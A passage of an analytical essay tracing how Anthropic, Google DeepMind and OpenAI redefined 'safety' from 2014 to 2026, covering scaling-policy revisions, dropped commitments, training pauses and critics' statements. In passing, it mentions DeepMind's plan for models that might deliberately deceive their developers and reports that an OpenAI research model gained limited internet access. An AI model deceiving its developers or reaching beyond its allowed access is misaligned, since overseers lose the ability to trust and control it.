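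Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, to some of its models in May 2025. On May 14 it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required the company to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main threat was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would not change this much. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was able to ease the standard in the same month that the company had to meet it.

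In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic described a "collective action problem" in which, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

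In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to achieve the highest level of security, since the research organization RAND had called a comparable standard "currently not possible".

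Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all its competitors near that level have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one of the rivals is careless, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The promises therefore don't cover a close race with a reckless competitor, which is what people who worry about a race fear most.

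In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It said it would publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances, and set public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It also promised not to use exit agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

The language in Anthropic's October prospectus changed less than the company's policy did. The prospectus's statement of purpose, about "the long-term benefit of humanity", was very close to one Anthropic was already using in 2023, so the absence of the word "safety" doesn't indicate a retreat from it.

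### Google DeepMind's framework and Google's principles

When DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google around 2014, safety meant deciding who would control AGI. Google's AI Principles of June 2018 were partly about misuse. In them, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. At these levels, a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. DeepMind planned to test its models regularly so that it would notice when they were approaching these levels.

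On February 4, 2025, Google became stricter about loss of control and more permissive about what governments could do with its technology. Google DeepMind's revised framework added a plan for dealing with models that might deliberately deceive their developers. Google's revised principles dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. In a post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google's 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose would have been much harder to reconcile with the old list.

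In neither text did Google deal with the question its founders had raised during their long negotiations, whether one corporation should control AGI.

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Google DeepMind took eight months, but the claim seems largely fair. The companies also adopted similar exceptions. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers took similar precautions. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic moved in the same direction when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

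### The meanings compared

| Company | Date | Text | Main meaning of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Around 2014 | Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | Preventing concentration of power |
| Google | June 2018 | AI Principles | Limiting misuse |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Limiting misuse, preventing loss of control |
| Google | February 2025 | Revised AI Principles | Limiting misuse, with fewer fixed bans |
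| OpenAI | December 2015 | Launch post | Preventing concentration of power |
| OpenAI | April 2018 | Charter | Restraining a race, preventing concentration of power |
| OpenAI | February 2019 | GPT-2 announcement | Limiting dangerous releases |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Learning about risks through gradual release |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Superalignment announcement | Preventing loss of control |
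| Anthropic | May 2021 | Investment announcement | Making AI reliable and steerable |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | *Core views on AI safety* | Preventing loss of control, avoiding races and upheaval |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | First Responsible Scaling Policy | Limiting misuse and loss of control, with a promise to pause |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 | The same dangers, without the promise to pause alone |

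Concentration of power is a major concern in the early texts of DeepMind and OpenAI but gets much less attention in the later safety frameworks. The companies still wrote about it elsewhere, and Altman was still warning about a "ring of power" in 2026. But tests for dangerous capabilities cannot show whether the company running them has too much power.

### Why the meanings changed

The companies may have changed what they meant by safety because they learned from real systems. If so, we would expect them to have relaxed their rules when models proved safer than expected and tightened them when models proved more dangerous. GPT-2's release fits this explanation well, because OpenAI published the full model after months without strong evidence of misuse. Google DeepMind's new measures against deceptive models also fit. Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause fits less well. Unclear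 test results are at least as good a reason for caution as for confidence, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Its difficulties with testing explain why it rewrote the thresholds, but not why it stopped promising to pause unilaterally.

Competition explains that better. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators.

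A company may refuse to stop alone for safety reasons, because it fears that careless rivals will build AGI first, or for commercial reasons, because it fears that rivals will take its customers. Anthropic's remaining promises could eventually help to distinguish these motives. If it gained a clear lead and then delayed a profitable model, fear of careless rivals would be the better explanation.

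Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it changed the commitments before reaching the levels where it expected them to become very hard to keep.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, went further and called the earlier policy a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used for marketing. In comments republished by the institute, she also said Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. This is partly a disagreement about which kind of safety matters most. People who care mainly about reliable products lost little when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

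OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain by commercial pressure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the pause, early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. After a research model then gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

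During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter standard, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim to have them yet. In 2023 it had emphasized what it could learn by releasing models, but now it was also asking whether a model was safe enough to keep training.

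The pauses make it hard to argue that OpenAI would never give up speed for safety. OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the second pause lasted less than two weeks and followed public embarrassment. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage makes it harder to judge how much pausing hurt the company. Altman, too, wanted rivals to join any longer slowdown.

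The companies also chose their words for particular audiences. According to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June 2026 that he put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25%. Soares writes that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a critic and was quoting selectively, and Amodei may not consider 10% high. Still, the two audiences would have come away with very different impressions.

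A company may change its wording to suit its audience, but that doesn't explain why it adds or drops a rule. The companies mostly added rules after learning that their models could do something new. Competition or commercial interest better explains why they gave up fixed limits, including the bans on weapons and surveillance, the caps on investors' profits and the promise to pause even if competitors did not.

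### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories rarely agree about AI. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), they included safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, all signed.

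*The MisAnthropic Statement* attacks Anthropic for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, while "quietly" weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they singled out Anthropic because they think it alone presents itself as a safety company.

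The accusation about racing is well founded, since Anthropic is trying to build the kind of AI it publicly warns about. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic pitches this work to investors as a core advantage. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The lobbying accusation is more debatable. Mowshowitz read a leaked draft of a bill from Anthropic and wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

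The signatories are so mixed that "not a safe AI company" has no single meaning. An accelerationist who signed is unlikely to want Anthropic to slow down, while Soares thinks the technology threatens everyone's life. Constantin quoted a statement by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, saying that the signatories were united by alarm at a company persuading itself that its dominance benefits everyone. So they mainly shared a fear of concentrated power. Some signatories also had competing interests, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

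An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company to Nolan later that month with its usual argument for a "race to the top", but did not answer the accusations one by one. The company also hoped to prove that a careful developer could make money. Its rivals did publish similar frameworks, which is some evidence of a race to the top. But companies can most easily compete on the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliable answers and protection against misuse. A customer gains little from choosing a supplier that would stop development while its rivals continued, and might lose access to better models.

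Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could be the best of the companies and still fall short of what the situation required. To him, its approach looked good if the problems were hard but solvable with care, and grim if they were much harder than that.

### Distrust as a reason to build

In most of these cases, people who thought a rival too dangerous to build AGI decided to build it themselves. Altman and Musk did not want Google to reach AGI first. Brockman and Sutskever came to fear Musk as they had feared Hassabis, and Anthropic's founders did not trust Altman. Soares says AI leaders excuse this by claiming that they "can't stop the train" but can race more safely than the competition. He does not dismiss the argument entirely, but says anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it necessary.

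DeepMind is a partial exception, because in 2010 it had hardly any rivals to distrust. Hassabis recalled expecting to have the field to himself for years. The founders later came to distrust Google, their owner, so they asked for a different legal structure instead of starting another company.

The companies also differed in whom they expected to restrain them. DeepMind's founders wanted outside directors with real votes, and Google refused. OpenAI had a nonprofit board that could fire its chief executive, but when it did, staff and investors forced it to take him back. Anthropic's founders had seen at OpenAI how much power an investor could obtain, and they kept most of the power at their own company. That protects its safety policy much more from shareholders than from the founders. Under the policy, Amodei and the officer responsible for it propose any changes, and the board approves them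 after consulting the outside trustees.
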